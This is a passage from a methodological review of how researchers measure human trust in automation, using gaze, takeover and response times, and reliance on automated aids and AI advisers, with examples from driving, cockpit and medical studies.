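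Finally, drivers need to look at the road to steer. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, analysed 41 studies with 1,482 participants in total and found that drivers were more likely to look away from the road under partial automation than in manual driving. Individual studies conflicted, and some found no increase in the total time drivers looked away. The overall finding is important for safety, but it is weak evidence about trust, because drivers have less need to look ahead when the car does the steering, even if they trust it no more than before.

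### Studies that found the expected relation

A 2016 simulator experiment by Hergeth and colleagues did the most to promote gaze as a measure of trust. While the car drove itself, 35 participants worked on a visual secondary task. Those who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often. Participants whose trust grew over the session also tended to monitor less as it went on, which is harder to attribute to stable differences in personality or looking habits. Hergeth and colleagues concluded that gaze is a more direct measure of trust than other behaviour, and that researchers might be able to infer trust from it "with further refinement".

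That conclusion is reasonably cautious, and it is compatible with Alsaid and colleagues' view that a questionnaire measures trust more directly than behaviour does, because Hergeth and colleagues compared gaze only with other behavioural measures.

Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, measured skin conductance as well as gaze. Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly from arousal. Participants who reported more trust looked at the road less, paid more attention to a secondary task and had lower skin conductance. Gaze and skin conductance together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone, which makes sense because arousal may help to distinguish a worried glance from an idle one. But adding a second predictor almost always improves a model's fit to the data used to build it, so predicting the ratings of new drivers would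 be a stronger test.

A thesis from the same university, Wang's *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (2018), probably describes the same experiment. One group rode in a simulated car that drove perfectly and another in one that drove poorly, and participants rated their trust after every drive. The perfect car received higher ratings, and trust was again negatively related to gaze.

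This design makes a relation between trust and gaze easier to find but harder to interpret. Suppose people in a car that drives well give an average trust rating of 6 and look at the road 20% of the time on average, while people in a car that drives badly average 3 and 50%. Suppose also that trust and looking are unrelated within each group. If the standard deviations within each group are 1 for ratings and 10 percentage points for looking, the correlation across everyone will be about −0.69. The bad driving might have lowered trust and, separately, made people look at the road more. Reporting the correlation within each group as well would show whether more trusting people look at the road less when the car behaves the same way.

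*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) pools three experiments in simulated cockpits, where participants performed several tasks at once and automation helped them to monitor a system. The paper distinguishes trust based on performance (how well the automation does its job), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers meant it to do). Participants with more performance-based trust looked at the automated task less, but the researchers found no such relation for trust based on process or purpose.

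This may be because looking at a gauge can show whether an alarm was right but reveals little about the designers' intentions, so a person who doubts those intentions has no particular reason to look more. If so, questionnaires that average all three kinds of trust will make the relation with gaze seem weaker than it is for performance alone. But detecting a correlation for only one kind of trust does not prove that the correlations differ, which would require comparing them directly.

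Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze transition entropy and automation trust in a multitasking workspace*, reanalysed the cockpit data and found that people with more performance-based trust had more random eye movements (higher entropy). They again found no relation for process-based or purpose-based trust. Because the data are the same, this is not an independent replication of the earlier result. Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, found that entropy fell when a tracking task required more continuous monitoring, so a low value may reflect a demanding task instead of low trust.

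In a newer, separate experiment reported in *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people perform a tracking task and a monitoring task over three sessions, with help from a signalling system that was right 70% of the time. Performance-based trust rose and participants looked at the monitoring task less, which fits the argument that gaze reflects trust. Practice could also have contributed to the drop in looking, because people who have learned to read a display quickly need to look at it less.

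### Studies that did not

Lee and Gutzwiller (2025) reviewed 22 articles on trust and gaze. About half found the expected negative relation, and the rest found none. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) also describe the findings of driving research as mixed. But in their own experiment, trust fell and monitoring rose when the drive became riskier (see the section on agreement across people, over time and between conditions).

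In the pod study, participants' gaze changed while their trust ratings stayed the same. A hidden operator drove the pod at walking pace, but participants believed it drove itself. On one journey it made a planned stop, which participants had entered on the display beforehand as the researchers had instructed. On another it stopped suddenly because a marshal, apparently absorbed in a phone call, walked in front of it. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each journey.

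| Measure | Expected stop | Unexpected stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating | 9.00 | 9.16 |
| Fixations on the view straight ahead | 21% | 47% |
| Fixations on the pod's display | 53% | 30% |
| Skin conductance after the stop | No clear change | Higher |

When the stop was unexpected, the share of fixations on the view ahead more than doubled and skin conductance rose. Heart rate did not differ significantly, and trust ratings barely differed. If gaze were a simple measure of trust, the ratings should have been clearly lower after the unexpected stop.

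The details of the experiment help explain the disagreement. In the unexpected stop, there was a person in front of the pod to look at. In the expected stop, passengers had to press "Resume" on the display, which is hard to do without looking at it. The sudden stop was also evidence that the pod worked, because it had apparently detected a pedestrian and braked. Passengers may have been startled, looked at the marshal and concluded that they could trust the pod. They gave their ratings at the end of the journey, by which time a brief loss of trust might have passed, and ratings above 9 left little room for an increase. The study shows that gaze can change greatly without a change in stated trust, but not that the two are unrelated when the scene and the task stay the same.

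A 2026 experiment at the Japan Automobile Research Institute tested whether a briefing of about five minutes before a drive can change trust and monitoring. The 55 participants had never used partial automation. One group received basic instructions, another learned how the system perceives its surroundings, and a third learned mainly about its limits. Participants then supervised a simulated car on a motorway for 15 minutes.

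Trust rose in all three groups, by 10 to 20 points on a 100-point scale, and the briefings made no detectable difference to the increase. But participants who had learned how the system works looked at the car's displays for longer than either of the other groups. They also responded faster to a takeover request than those who had learned about the system's limits. So a briefing can apparently change where people look without changing how much they trust the car, perhaps because it helps them understand what the displays mean.

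This result needs some caution. Each group had only 15 to 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on trust. The finding about displays was exploratory, and the two scanning measures the researchers had chosen in advance did not differ between groups. The gaze data cover only 24 seconds around the moment another car cut in, whereas participants gave their last trust rating several minutes later, after an emergency takeover.

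The experiment offers only indirect evidence on whether trusting drivers look less. Drivers whose trust grew more reported more mind-wandering (r = 0.30), and those who reported more mind-wandering scanned the road in a less structured way (r = −0.36). Correlations of this size do not show that growing trust led to poorer scanning, because they are compatible with almost any correlation between trust growth and structured scanning, from nearly −1 to about +0.78.

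Even the direction of the relation between trust and gaze depends on which area researchers analyse. In a simulation of conditional automation with 34 participants, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, found that people with more trust looked at in-car displays more often and for longer. This may reflect the expected relation, in which people with more trust watch the road less, since they cannot look at the display and the road at once. However, a researcher who counted glances at the display as checks on the automation would conclude that people with more trust check it more.

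### What might explain the split

The literature may be split simply because most of these studies are small. If the true correlation between trust and monitoring were −0.3 everywhere, a study with 35 participants would have about a 42% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, and one with 45 participants about a 52% chance. Around half of such studies would then find the expected relation and half would find none, which is roughly the split Lee and Gutzwiller found.

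If the true correlation were zero, only about one study in 40 would find a significant negative relation by chance, which is fewer than one in a set of 22 on average. Selective publication and the freedom to choose among gaze scores could raise the number, but probably not to half of the studies. Most likely, trust and monitoring have a modest negative relation on average.

Differences in study design may still matter, most plausibly whether participants had something else to look at. Hergeth, Walker, Zhang and the cockpit researchers all gave participants a competing task, so every look at the road or the gauges took time from that task. People who trust the automation can then save effort by looking less. The drivers in Japan had no such choice because their assigned task was to supervise, and the pod passengers had little to do except look around. Whether participants were allowed to look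 away may matter for the same reason. If so, gaze would be a better sign of trust under conditional automation than under partial automation.

Some study designs also produce larger differences in trust than others, such as those that compare a good car with a bad one. When nearly everyone gives a trust rating of 9, there is almost no variation to relate to gaze. The results could also depend on the wording of the trust questions, if only performance-based trust affects gaze, and on the delay between the gaze recording and the rating.

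The evidence for all of these explanations is weak, because they come from comparing a handful of experiments that also differ in their vehicles, participants, questionnaires and gaze scores. The competing-task explanation has the strongest support, since it fits the logic of the argument and most of the positive results, but it remains a hypothesis. A direct test would put everyone in the same car, give a randomly chosen half of them a video to watch, and check whether trust predicts gaze more strongly in that half. If the true correlation were −0.3 in one half and zero in the other, the test would need about 170 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many people as most of these studies had in total.

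## Response times as a sign of trust or caution

Researchers interpret slow responses sometimes as trust and sometimes as caution. If a driver is slow to brake when an automated car heads for an obstacle, the usual explanation is that the driver trusted the car to deal with it. If a doctor is slow to accept an AI adviser's suggestion, it is usually that the doctor doubted the suggestion and was checking it. Both explanations may be right, but researchers can't tell which applies from the response time alone. They also need some evidence of what the person was doing in the meantime.

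### When the clock starts and stops

Four timing measures are common in this field. One of them uses a probe signal, an extra light, sound or picture that researchers present at intervals to test how much attention a person has to spare. (A later section covers crossing initiation time, a similar measure for pedestrians.)

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | How the choice affects the result |
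|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | The car requests a takeover, or fails | First control action | Times are shorter if touching the wheel counts as an action |
| Time to first glance at the road | The request or failure | Gaze reaches the road | Drivers already looking at the road score zero, and leaving them out makes the group seem slower |
| Decision time before accepting advice | The advice appears | The person accepts it | Reading counts as hesitation, so longer advice seems to cause more doubt |
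| Reaction time to a probe signal | The signal appears | The person brakes or presses a button | With a time limit, the slowest responses may count as misses and drop out of the average |

Whether trust goes with faster or slower responses can depend on which area a person must look at to end the timing. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, drivers with more trust were quicker to look at a tablet during automated driving but slower to look at the central mirror. These were two significant results from many tests, so they need replication.

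A test-track experiment shows how much the starting point matters. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 people supervised a car that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by someone in the back seat. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary balloon car in the road. The automation did not brake or warn the participants, so they had to steer or brake to avoid a collision. Afterwards they rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation.

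The median driver with low trust began steering 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.10 seconds for the median driver with high trust. The table converts these figures into response times using three possible starting points.

| Clock starts when | Low trust | High trust | Extra time with high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object first comes into view, before the car in front hides it again | 9.1 s | 9.9 s | 9% |
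| The car in front starts to change lanes | 1.6 s | 2.4 s | about 50% |
| The object is fully visible | 0.6 s | 1.4 s | about 140% |

The difference is 0.8 seconds in every row, but it can look trivial or enormous when expressed as a percentage. Pipkorn and colleagues avoided this problem by counting time backwards from the object.

Researchers also have to decide how to record response times for people who never respond. In this experiment 21 drivers hit the object, and about half of them never steered. For those who never steered, Pipkorn and colleagues used the moment of collision, the latest possible time. All 21 had reported high trust, so leaving out those who never steered would have made the high-trust group seem faster than it was.

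### The stages of a takeover

In a takeover, the driver notices that something has happened, judges what it is, decides whether to act, and moves. The times below are invented examples for five drivers whose car fails to react to an obstacle.

| Driver | Noticing | Judging | Deciding | Moving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 2.0 s |
| Trusts the car to act | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.3 s | 0.6 s | 3.0 s |
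| Watching a video | 1.5 s | 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Checks the mirrors first | 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Tired | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.8 s | 3.0 s |

Four of the drivers take 3.0 seconds, each for a different reason, and the one who checks the mirrors may well make the safest manoeuvre of the five. Recording when each driver first looks at the road, as well as when they steer, helps to tell these reasons apart. A late first glance suggests distraction or fatigue, while an early glance followed by late steering suggests trust or careful checking. Mirror glances may then help to distinguish trust from careful checking.

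There is some evidence that different factors affect the early and late stages of a takeover. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of the traffic situation were quicker to redirect their gaze and operate the mode switch after a takeover request. Takeover time depended mainly on drivers' spare mental capacity, and also accounting for their awareness did little to improve the prediction.

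People who notice something sooner don't always act sooner. On the test track, drivers showed surprise about two seconds earlier for a balloon car than for a garbage bag, probably because the car was larger, but they did not steer significantly earlier.

Ratings can also be in seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a simulated car travelling at 100 km/h requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would reach a collision ahead. Participants then said how much more or less time they would have preferred, from −10 to +10 seconds. A driver who took over in 2 seconds but wanted 5 more would have responded quickly and still felt rushed, which the takeover time alone would not show. Participants were also told to drop their secondary task immediately, so trust probably had less effect on their takeover times.

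### Trust and late steering on the test track

Drivers with high and low trust showed surprise at about the same time, 7.6 and 7.3 seconds before reaching the object, but high-trust drivers acted later. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, the median high-trust driver took hold of it 1.2 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 2.4 seconds for the median low-trust driver. High-trust drivers also steered later. Trust therefore seems to have affected the decision to act more than noticing. All but one of the participants had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so gaze during that time would not have revealed the difference.

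Drivers apparently waited for the car to act. In a related analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the automation to intervene, although the researchers had warned participants that it might not handle objects in the lane.

The main weakness is that participants rated their trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit a balloon car had an obvious reason to say they had trusted the automation to avoid it, while those who had steered around it had reason to say they hadn't. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association rather than proof that trust delayed the response.

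Among drivers who avoided the object, those with high trust responded only slightly later than those with low trust. Much of the overall difference therefore comes from the drivers who crashed, and the crash could easily have influenced their trust ratings. Ratings taken just before the object appeared would be better evidence of a link between trust and response time.

### Slow responses to probe signals

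In Zhang and colleagues' study, 48 drivers watched news or variety shows while pictures of pedestrians appeared at the sides of the simulator screen every 20 to 100 seconds. Drivers had to brake as soon as they saw one, and a response counted as correct only if it came within 2.1 seconds. The high-trust group was slower and less accurate than the low-trust group. It was probably slower because its drivers took longer to notice the pedestrians.

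Drivers had to brake whatever the car did, so they had no reason to wait for the automation. It is more likely that the more trusting drivers responded more slowly because they were watching the video. Drivers who spent longer looking ahead were more accurate. Gender alone explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy, while gender and time spent looking ahead together explained about 30%. If this explanation is right, trust led to distraction, which slowed the response.

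The difference between the groups was largest in the first ten minutes and had disappeared from the accuracy scores by the last ten. A researcher who tested drivers only at the end of the half hour would have concluded that trust made no difference. Perhaps the less trusting drivers had relaxed by then. (A later section covers responses to failures after repeated drives.)

### Trust and readiness to take over

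People may trust an automated car while knowing that they are not ready to take over from it. In *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 32 people each made 16 simulated journeys under conditional automation. On half the journeys they could use only one type of smartphone app, such as video or games, and on the other half they could choose apps and switch between them. The takeover request came either 4 or 8 seconds before the hazard. Participants gave ratings out of 100 after each journey.

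| Median | One type of app | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car | 71 | 78 |
| Readiness to take over | 62 | 52 |
| Fixations on traffic in the 20 seconds before the request | 1 | 0 |

When participants could choose apps freely, they reported higher trust and lower readiness. A study that measured only trust would have missed the drop in readiness, which matters more for safety. However, participants gave these ratings after the takeover, so a clumsy manoeuvre may have led them to rate their earlier readiness lower.

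Drivers who paid more attention to their phones made sharper sideways movements after the takeover request, and this relation was stronger when they could choose their apps freely. The researchers found no such difference for reaction time. They did not report whether drivers who felt less ready responded more slowly, so the study does not show that self-rated readiness predicts takeover time.

### When trust goes with faster responses

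Some studies link trust to faster takeovers instead. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes one study in which drivers took over sooner when the car was highly reliable. In another, a colour-themed display made the car's interface seem more trustworthy and led to faster takeovers.

One possible explanation is that drivers who trust a car also trust its takeover requests and act on them immediately, while doubtful drivers look around first. On the test track there was no request, so trusting the car meant waiting. But this can't explain everything, because a clear display may speed up drivers whether or not they trust it, and *Do you trust me?* cites earlier research that found that people with more trust took longer to take over.

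*Do you trust me?* examined how drivers reacted when a car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard. Most did not intervene. The study included no questions about trust, but concluded from their inaction that the drivers trusted the car, because earlier research had linked trust to inaction during takeovers. The inference is plausible, but the drivers may have had too little time to react.

Trust in other people may also be related to reaction times. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* found that young men who were more trusting of other people had less initial trust in automation, but reacted more slowly in semi-automated driving. A researcher who took slow reactions as a sign of trust would have wrongly concluded that these men had more initial trust in automation.

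### Separating caution from uncertainty

The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, gives researchers a way to separate some causes of slow decisions. It treats a choice between two options, such as accepting or rejecting an AI adviser's suggestion, as a running total of evidence. The total starts at 0 and drifts towards the right answer at an average speed v, with random fluctuations along the way. The person chooses the right answer if the total reaches +A and the wrong one if it reaches −A. Cautious people have a high threshold A, and people who find the evidence hard to judge have a low drift v. If the fluctuations have a standard size of 1, then

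probability of a correct choice = 1 / (1 + e^(−2Av))

mean decision time = (A / v) × tanh(Av)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which approaches 1 as Av grows. The response time that a computer records also includes the time needed to read the advice and press the key.

Suppose that two people each judge many suggestions from the same adviser.

| | Cautious person | Uncertain person |
|---|---|---|
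| Drift (v) | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Threshold (A) | 2.07 | 1.43 |
| Mean decision time | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Standard deviation of decision times | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Correct choices | 98% | 64% |

A cautious person and an uncertain person can have the same mean response time. The cautious person understands the system's suggestions well but wants a lot of evidence before choosing, while the uncertain person learns little from each second of thought and settles for less evidence. A researcher who had only the mean times would call them equally hesitant. However, the cautious person's choices are clearly more accurate, and the uncertain person's times vary more.

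The model could represent trust as a starting total closer to "accept" than to "reject". A trusting person would then accept suggestions faster and reject them more slowly, and their overall mean response time might hardly change. Researchers should therefore record the times of rejections as well as acceptances.

The model needs many decisions from each person, but takeover experiments often stage only a few emergencies. It also assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, whereas an obstacle in the road looks larger and larger as the car approaches. Pipkorn and colleagues discuss a related account in which drivers act once they have accumulated enough evidence from this visual expansion. With only one emergency per driver, researchers cannot tell whether trusting drivers tolerated more expansion because they expected the car to act, which resembles a higher threshold, or accumulated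 the evidence more slowly, which resembles a lower drift.

### People's estimates of their own time

Researchers sometimes ask participants how much time a system saved them instead of measuring it. A trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows how wrong these estimates can be. The trial examined perceived productivity, not trust, but participants in trust studies have the same difficulty estimating their own speed.

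Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI tools for each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

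The task times were also self-reported, but for tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% by the recordings and 24% by the programmers' logs. The programmers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged only the effect of AI, perhaps because they never saw how long the same task would have taken without it. Some may also have thought they were working faster because the work felt easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the programmers kept using the main AI tool after the trial.

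AI tools have improved greatly since early 2025, and METR's later work suggests a speed-up. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described a follow-up trial and estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for ten of the original programmers and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no effect. They probably understate the speed-up, because 30% to 50% of the programmers held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Task times had also become harder to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken.

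Self-reported gains are much larger. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used transcripts of seven staff members' work with an AI coding agent to estimate that AI sped up those tasks by a factor of 1.5 to 13, but treated these figures as a soft upper limit.

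A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave all participants the same task, making a program run faster, so that they could not choose their own. People using the AI model Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone used AI, the pilot measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working without AI.

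## Stated trust and actual reliance

Response times measure how readily people act, but many studies simply record whether people let the system do the job at all. On average, people who say they trust a system more also leave more to it, as expected if trust guides reliance. But the relation is so weak that a trust rating is little help in predicting what a particular person will do.

### Reliance, compliance and delegation

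Reliance is a broad term, so researchers usually split it into narrower measures. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, studied US Army aviators who could hand any of four simulated cockpit tasks to automation. They defined delegation as switching the automation on unprompted, and compliance as switching it on after an on-screen prompt. They measured reliance as the share of time the automation was on. An aviator who hands over a task early and leaves the automation running scores high on delegation and reliance, but may never get a chance to comply, because prompts appear only when performance drops.

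Research on alarms uses the words "compliance" and "reliance" differently. Patton (2023) explains in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* that compliance in this research means accepting an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means accepting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, while missed problems tend to reduce reliance. A nurse who ignores a monitor's constant beeping may still assume the patient is fine when the monitor is silent, and a researcher who recorded only the nurse's responses to beeps would miss this.

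With an AI adviser, researchers can ask people for their own answer first and then see how far they move towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) used this approach with 89 people who estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a pattern. Someone who first answers 40% orange, receives a recommendation of 60% and settles on 50% has a weight of advice of 0.5. Studies typically report an average of about 0.3, but people with different habits can have the same average. Someone who never compromises, ignoring the advice 70% of the time and adopting it completely the other 30%, also averages 0.3.

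To measure reliance on yes-or-no advice, researchers can count how often people switch their answer when they and the adviser disagree. Counting how often the final answer matches the advice would exaggerate reliance. If a person and an adviser are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on 68% of questions even if the person never looks at the advice.

### One action, several causes

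Suppose four doctors each accept an AI adviser's suggestion that an X-ray shows no fracture. The log file records the same response for all four, but their reasons differ. The first trusts the adviser. The second has twenty patients waiting and no time to look properly. The third is newly qualified and doubts the adviser, but doubts their own reading more. The fourth would rather ask a radiologist, but none is on duty.

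*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about behavioural measures in general. Researchers can learn more by changing the circumstances. If the queue disappears, the overworked doctor should start checking X-rays again, while the trusting doctor may carry on as before. If a radiologist comes on duty, the fourth doctor should stop using the adviser.

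*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes two opposing effects of difficulty on reliance in diagnostic tasks. A harder case may make people feel that they need help, sometimes so much that they defer to a system when they could do better alone. But the system also makes more errors on hard cases, and people who notice these errors may rely on it less.

### Comparing the machine with oneself

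The best-known account of how self-confidence affects reliance comes from Lee and Moray's experiments in the early 1990s. They proposed that people compare their trust in the machine with their confidence in doing the task themselves, and tend to use the machine when their trust is higher. The table applies this rule to four invented operators who rate their trust and self-confidence out of 10.

| Operator | Trust in the machine | Self-confidence | Difference | Predicted choice |
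|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 9 | −1 | Manual control |
| B | 8 | 5 | +3 | Automation |
| C | 4 | 2 | +2 | Automation |
| D | 4 | 7 | −3 | Manual control |

One of the two trusting operators uses the automation, and so does one of the two distrustful ones, so the correlation between trust and use is zero. Yet trust affects all four operators' decisions. If operator A's trust rose from 8 to 10, for example, A would switch to the automation. A researcher who measured only trust would wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

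Patton tested the idea on about 150 students who matched package codes while watching a truck fill up. An automated aid could flash a message when the truck was ready to leave, and it was right about 86% of the time. After trying the task with and without the aid, students decided twice whether to have it on. Those who never chose it reported less trust than the others, but trust did not distinguish students who chose it once from those who chose it twice. Self-confidence differed across all three groups and was highest among students who never chose the aid and lowest among those who chose it twice. The gap between self-confidence and trust was also smaller the more often students chose the aid.

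This supports Lee and Moray's comparison, but not as an exact rule. If it were exact, most of the students would have refused the aid, because their average self-confidence was about 6.4 out of 10 and their average trust about 5.4. Instead, between 55% and 60% turned it on, probably because they gave up little by accepting help and still decided when to send the truck. They also gave their ratings after choosing, so using the aid may have raised their trust in it, or they may have adjusted their ratings to justify the choice.

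In a second experiment, 50 people tried to identify a hostile ship among many on a screen. Use of an automated aid correlated with trust at 0.25 and with the difference between trust and self-confidence at 0.27, but neither correlation was statistically significant. The aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but people who performed badly on their own were no more likely to use it (r = 0.007). Self-confidence can therefore affect whether people rely on an aid without being a good indicator of who needs it.

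### How strong is the relation on average?

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews research that measured both trust and reliance, called dependence in the paper. The average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more. A similar review in Patton's dissertation, from the year before, puts the average at 0.15, which means that trust accounts for about 2% of the variation in reliance. With that correlation, about 55 of every 100 people in the more trusting half of a large group would rely on the system more than the median person, compared with 50 if trust and reliance were unrelated.

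The 25 correlations in the dissertation vary widely, from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest comes from an experiment with six people. Their average is 0.15 when all count equally and 0.16 when larger samples count for more, though a single paper carries about half the weight in the second figure. The correlation may also depend on the type of reliance. In work by Huegli and colleagues, trust had small positive correlations with reliance (0.13 to 0.20) and negative ones with compliance (−0.22 to −0.03), but in some other experiments the correlation between trust and compliance was above 0.4.

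Patton reports a stronger correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, and suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The evidence is weak because this figure averages only three correlations, two from the 35 drivers in Hergeth's experiment and one from six people.

Self-confidence alone probably cannot explain why the relation between trust and reliance is so weak. Suppose that reliance depended entirely on the difference between trust and self-confidence, that both varied equally across people, and that the correlation between them was ρ. The correlation between trust and reliance would then be

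r = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Suppose reliance depended only on the difference between trust and self-confidence, and the two varied equally. Trust would then correlate with reliance at 0.71 if trust and self-confidence were unrelated, and at 0.5 if they correlated at 0.5. A correlation as low as 0.15 would require trust and self-confidence to correlate at more than 0.9, which would make them nearly the same thing. So other influences on reliance, such as workload, must also weaken the correlation, as must errors in measuring trust and reliance (see the section on why the two kinds of measure diverge).

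Patton and Wickens also looked at experiments that varied the system's reliability. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as reliance. If an upgrade raised the average trust rating by 20 points out of 100, reliance might rise by only about 10. Trust and reliance can therefore both respond to the same improvement, even though one is a poor guide to how much the other changes.

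Stated trust and reliance do not always change together. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 people whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, which was difficult because the split was 51 to 49. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own answer, and participants could switch to it. Over 300 trials, the aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for half of the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. But when the aid disagreed with participants, the share of times they switched to its answer tended to rise as the aid improved and fall as it declined. These two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant on its own.

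Holland and colleagues conclude that reliance can change independently of trust. A simpler explanation may be that participants never noticed how accurate the aid was. Suppose someone's first answer is right 70% of the time. When the aid disagrees, they switch 40% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 25% of the time if it was right, because they are less sure of their wrong answers. A perfect aid disagrees with them only when they are wrong, so they switch in 40% of disagreements. When an aid is right only half the time, their first answer is right in 70% of disagreements, so they switch in about 30%. Their reliance would seem to follow the aid's accuracy, even though they judged every disagreement in the same way.

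### Army aviators who could hand over tasks

Ranes and colleagues tested 17 aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications, all at the same time. The automation was about 70% accurate in two trials and 90% in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation (trait trust), and after each trial they rated their trust in the automation they had just used on the Jian scale (state trust).

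Aviators who scored higher on the trait trust questionnaire also scored higher on the state trust questionnaire. But neither score significantly predicted delegation, compliance or the share of time that the automation was on (the lowest p-value was 0.39). Delegation varied greatly with the type of task.

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 (87%) |
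| Tracking | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Communications | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 (35%) |

Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators handed over resource management and tracking more often because these tasks need continuous attention. But compliance with prompts depended on workload. Aviators rated their workload at 20.8 on average when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. This fits the example of the overworked doctor, who accepts help because there is too much to do.

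The aviators used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% accurate. They may have considered both good enough, as Ranes and colleagues propose, or five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference while doing four things at once.

Ranes and colleagues interpret the results as a gap between belief and behaviour, but 17 people are too few to establish that there is no relation. Even if trait trust and reliance had shown a correlation of exactly zero in this group, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to +0.48. The study can rule out a very strong correlation, such as 0.7, but not the average of 0.15 from Patton's review, or even twice that. Four trials per person give somewhat more information about state trust, but each aviator had only one trait score. The finding about tasks is more secure because every aviator faced all four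 tasks in every trial, so the tasks can be compared within each person.

### Following advice from AI

Research on AI advisers has found similar gaps. Love and colleagues describe an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered multiple-choice comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Participants' stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that Schmitt and colleagues coined the term "trust reliance paradox". The result is a paradox only if trust is supposed to determine reliance, and other experiments that Love and colleagues cite found a strong relation between the two. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of research on AI advice, reports that when people's stated trust falls, their reliance does not consistently fall with it, and that few of the studies measured what people did after the system's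 performance got worse.

Questions about the advice itself might predict reliance better than questions about technology in general. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire with five trust items, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", and five distrust items. Each of 385 people in the UK read a description of a patient's symptoms and chose between seeking emergency care, seeing a doctor within days and waiting for the problem to pass. They then read advice from an AI model, chose again and filled in the questionnaires.

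The first choices of 239 participants already matched the advice, so these participants could not switch to it. Kopka and colleagues therefore calculated the correlations with reliance from the other 146, counting people as relying on the advice if they changed their choice to match it.

| Questionnaire | Correlation with following the advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | 0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
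| TAIGHA distrust items | −0.19 | −0.34 to −0.02 |
| Jian scale | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| General propensity to trust technology | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

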